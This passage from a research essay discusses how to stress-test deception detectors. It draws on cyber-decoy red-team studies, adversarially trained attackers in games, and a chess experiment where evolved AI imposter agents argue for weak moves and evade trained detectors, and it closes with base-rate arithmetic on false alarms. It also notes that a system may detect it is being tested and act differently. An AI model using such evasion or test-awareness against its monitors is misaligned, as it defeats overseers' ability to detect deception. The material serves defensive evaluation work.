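The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues give an overall average of 1.4 reported successes for the two decoy groups, which is lower than either group's average, so the figures can't all describe the same set of people. They also left out comparisons that were not statistically significant. Adding 50 decoys doubled the number of possible targets, so some of the delay may have come from the size of the network, though this matters less to a defender, who benefits either way.

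A more important limit is that a vague warning doesn't tell an attacker how the decoys work. An earlier pilot followed one team of three red-teamers through four exercises, about six months apart:

- **They knew nothing about decoys.** Decoys made up 19 percent of the machines but drew 83 percent of the attacks.
- **They knew there were decoys.** They became more cautious but still could not identify or avoid them.
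- **They believed there were decoys, but there were none.** They spent a long time looking, confidently labelled some real machines as decoys, and never realised that there were none.
- **They had the decoy system's user guide.** They still found decoys hard to identify, but they knew what triggered an alert and avoided detection.

To avoid detection in the last exercise, the team had to use slower, older methods and stop sending traffic over the network. The decoys therefore still hindered the attackers, despite no longer revealing them. A single team that had already taken part three times is limited evidence, but it suggests that the main study's perfect alert record would not hold against attackers who know the system.

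The main study also gave participants little time to learn. Few correctly identified a decoy during the two days of testing, and none appeared to use that knowledge to avoid others. No live defenders were present to punish careless attackers. All the participants came from US companies, so criminals or foreign intelligence services might behave differently.

### A test procedure

The evidence from Go and the decoy pilot supports a test in which somebody actively tries to defeat the detector. The steps are as follows:

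1. **Fix the threat model.** Write down what the attacker wants, what it can do and observe, and how much time and computation it has. Without these limits, nobody can tell whether a successful attack is a realistic threat.
2. **Let the attacker know the detector.** Give it a copy to practise against, or the user guide if the attackers are people. If real opponents are unlikely to get this access, run a second test without it and report both results.
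3. **Train a best response.** Freeze the detector and train attackers to beat it, starting from several different strategies.
4. **Report the worst case.** Give the success rate of the best attacker found, together with the resources it used and the detector's false-alarm rate on honest cases.
5. **Retrain the detector on the successful attacks.** Measure the false-alarm rate again, because a detector can catch more deceivers simply by accusing more people.
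6. **Repeat with new attackers.** Include at least one that did not develop from the earlier attackers.

Freezing the detector makes the third step much easier. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, explains that an attacker has an ordinary learning problem when its opponent's rules never change. A small neural network is then enough for the attacker, even if the original program needed a larger one.

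A weak attack can make a detector look safer than it is. During the nine rounds of training in Go, the fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against. The ninth attacker then beat all of those versions, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck on poor strategies. The worst case reported is therefore only the worst the testers found, and a real opponent may find something worse.

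Ordinary matches can't replace tests against a trained adversary. In tests on a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched in direct play were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it. The researchers made only one run per defence, so luck may explain part of the gap.

Human attackers can also find weaknesses that trained AI attackers miss. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used trained opponents to measure how exploitable programs were at the fighting game Street Fighter. Programs trained in two-player settings were generally harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting. Even so, people beat the programs fairly consistently by playing defensively and using well-timed low kicks.

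Testers also need a stopping rule, and a sensible one is to stop once every successful attack takes more resources than any likely opponent would use, and to resume if attacks start to need fewer resources. Even then, attackers in a simulation can use only the moves its designers included, so some human testers should be free to try anything the threat model doesn't forbid. A system may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in real use.

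*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) comes close to this procedure. In the study, four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro play chess as a team, discussing each move and voting on it. In some games, one of them is an imposter that argues for a weak move. The researchers evolved 240 imposter strategies, selecting those that did the most damage and evaded detectors trained on earlier strategies.

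The same model missed 61 percent of imposters when asked to read the discussions and pick them out. A small language model trained for the job did much better. When it silently expelled any agent it rated more likely than not to be the imposter, the team finished with a median advantage of 262 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Without a detector, the same strategies left the team 284.5 centipawns behind.

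Some of that improvement may have come from the set-up, because the same agent was the imposter throughout each game with expulsions, so one correct expulsion removed the threat, whereas the role moved between agents in the games without a detector. The detector had never seen these imposters' strategies, so the test was harder than one on familiar attacks. But the imposters had evolved to evade earlier detectors, not the final one, and evolving new imposters against the final detector would be a harder test.

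### How many alarms are right

A detector can pass all these tests and still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose one person in 1,000 is a deceiver, and a detector catches 95 percent of deceivers but also flags 2 percent of honest people. Among 100,000 people there are 100 deceivers and 99,900 honest people. The detector flags 95 of the deceivers and 1,998 of the honest people, so the share of alarms that are right is

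95 / (95 + 1,998) = 4.5 percent

In odds form, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 47.5 raises the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 21.

A laboratory test can easily hide this problem. If half the people in the test are deceivers, 98 percent of the same detector's alarms will be right. The next table shows the effect of changing other factors while the rate stays at one deceiver in 1,000.

| Change | Deceivers caught | Honest people flagged | Alarms that are right |
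|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 95% | 2% | 4.5% |
| **The detector catches every deceiver** | 100% | 2% | 4.8% |
| **False alarms become much rarer** | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| **Half the deceivers it used to catch learn to evade it** | 47.5% | 2% | 2.3% |
| **An opponent makes honest people look suspicious** | 95% | 10% | 0.9% |

When deceivers are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few deceivers. Decoys have an advantage here because, as Ferguson-Walter and colleagues point out, legitimate users have no reason to contact a decoy, so it produces few false alarms. If one user in 1,000 were an intruder, and a decoy caught half of intruders but flagged one honest user in 10,000, about 83 percent of its alarms would be right.

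Testers need many honest cases to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is very low. If the detector flags none of 3,000 honest people, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent. If they test only 100 honest people and see no false alarms, the true rate could still be nearly 3 percent.

A second detector can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, 69 percent of the people both detectors flag will be deceivers. As with planted reports, though, the errors may not be independent, so testers should measure how the two detectors perform together.

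Whether 4.5 percent is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A flagged person is about 45 times as likely to be deceptive as the average person tested, so an alarm may justify a quick, harmless check. It would not justify an arrest or an attack, because about 21 of every 22 people flagged are honest.

Warning a team about a possible imposter can do harm even if the warning accuses no one. In Le Mercier and colleagues' chess experiment, a team with no imposter finished a median of 198 centipawns ahead. When the researchers warned the agents that there might be an imposter, this fell to 46.5, and some honest agents accused each other or even themselves. When there was an imposter using one of the strongest strategies, the warning raised the team's median result from 284.5 behind to 145 ahead. If we treat these medians as averages, the warning is worthwhile only when more than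 about 26 percent of games have an imposter. That threshold is rough because each condition had only 20 games, but a general warning would clearly do more harm than good if only one game in 1,000 had an imposter.
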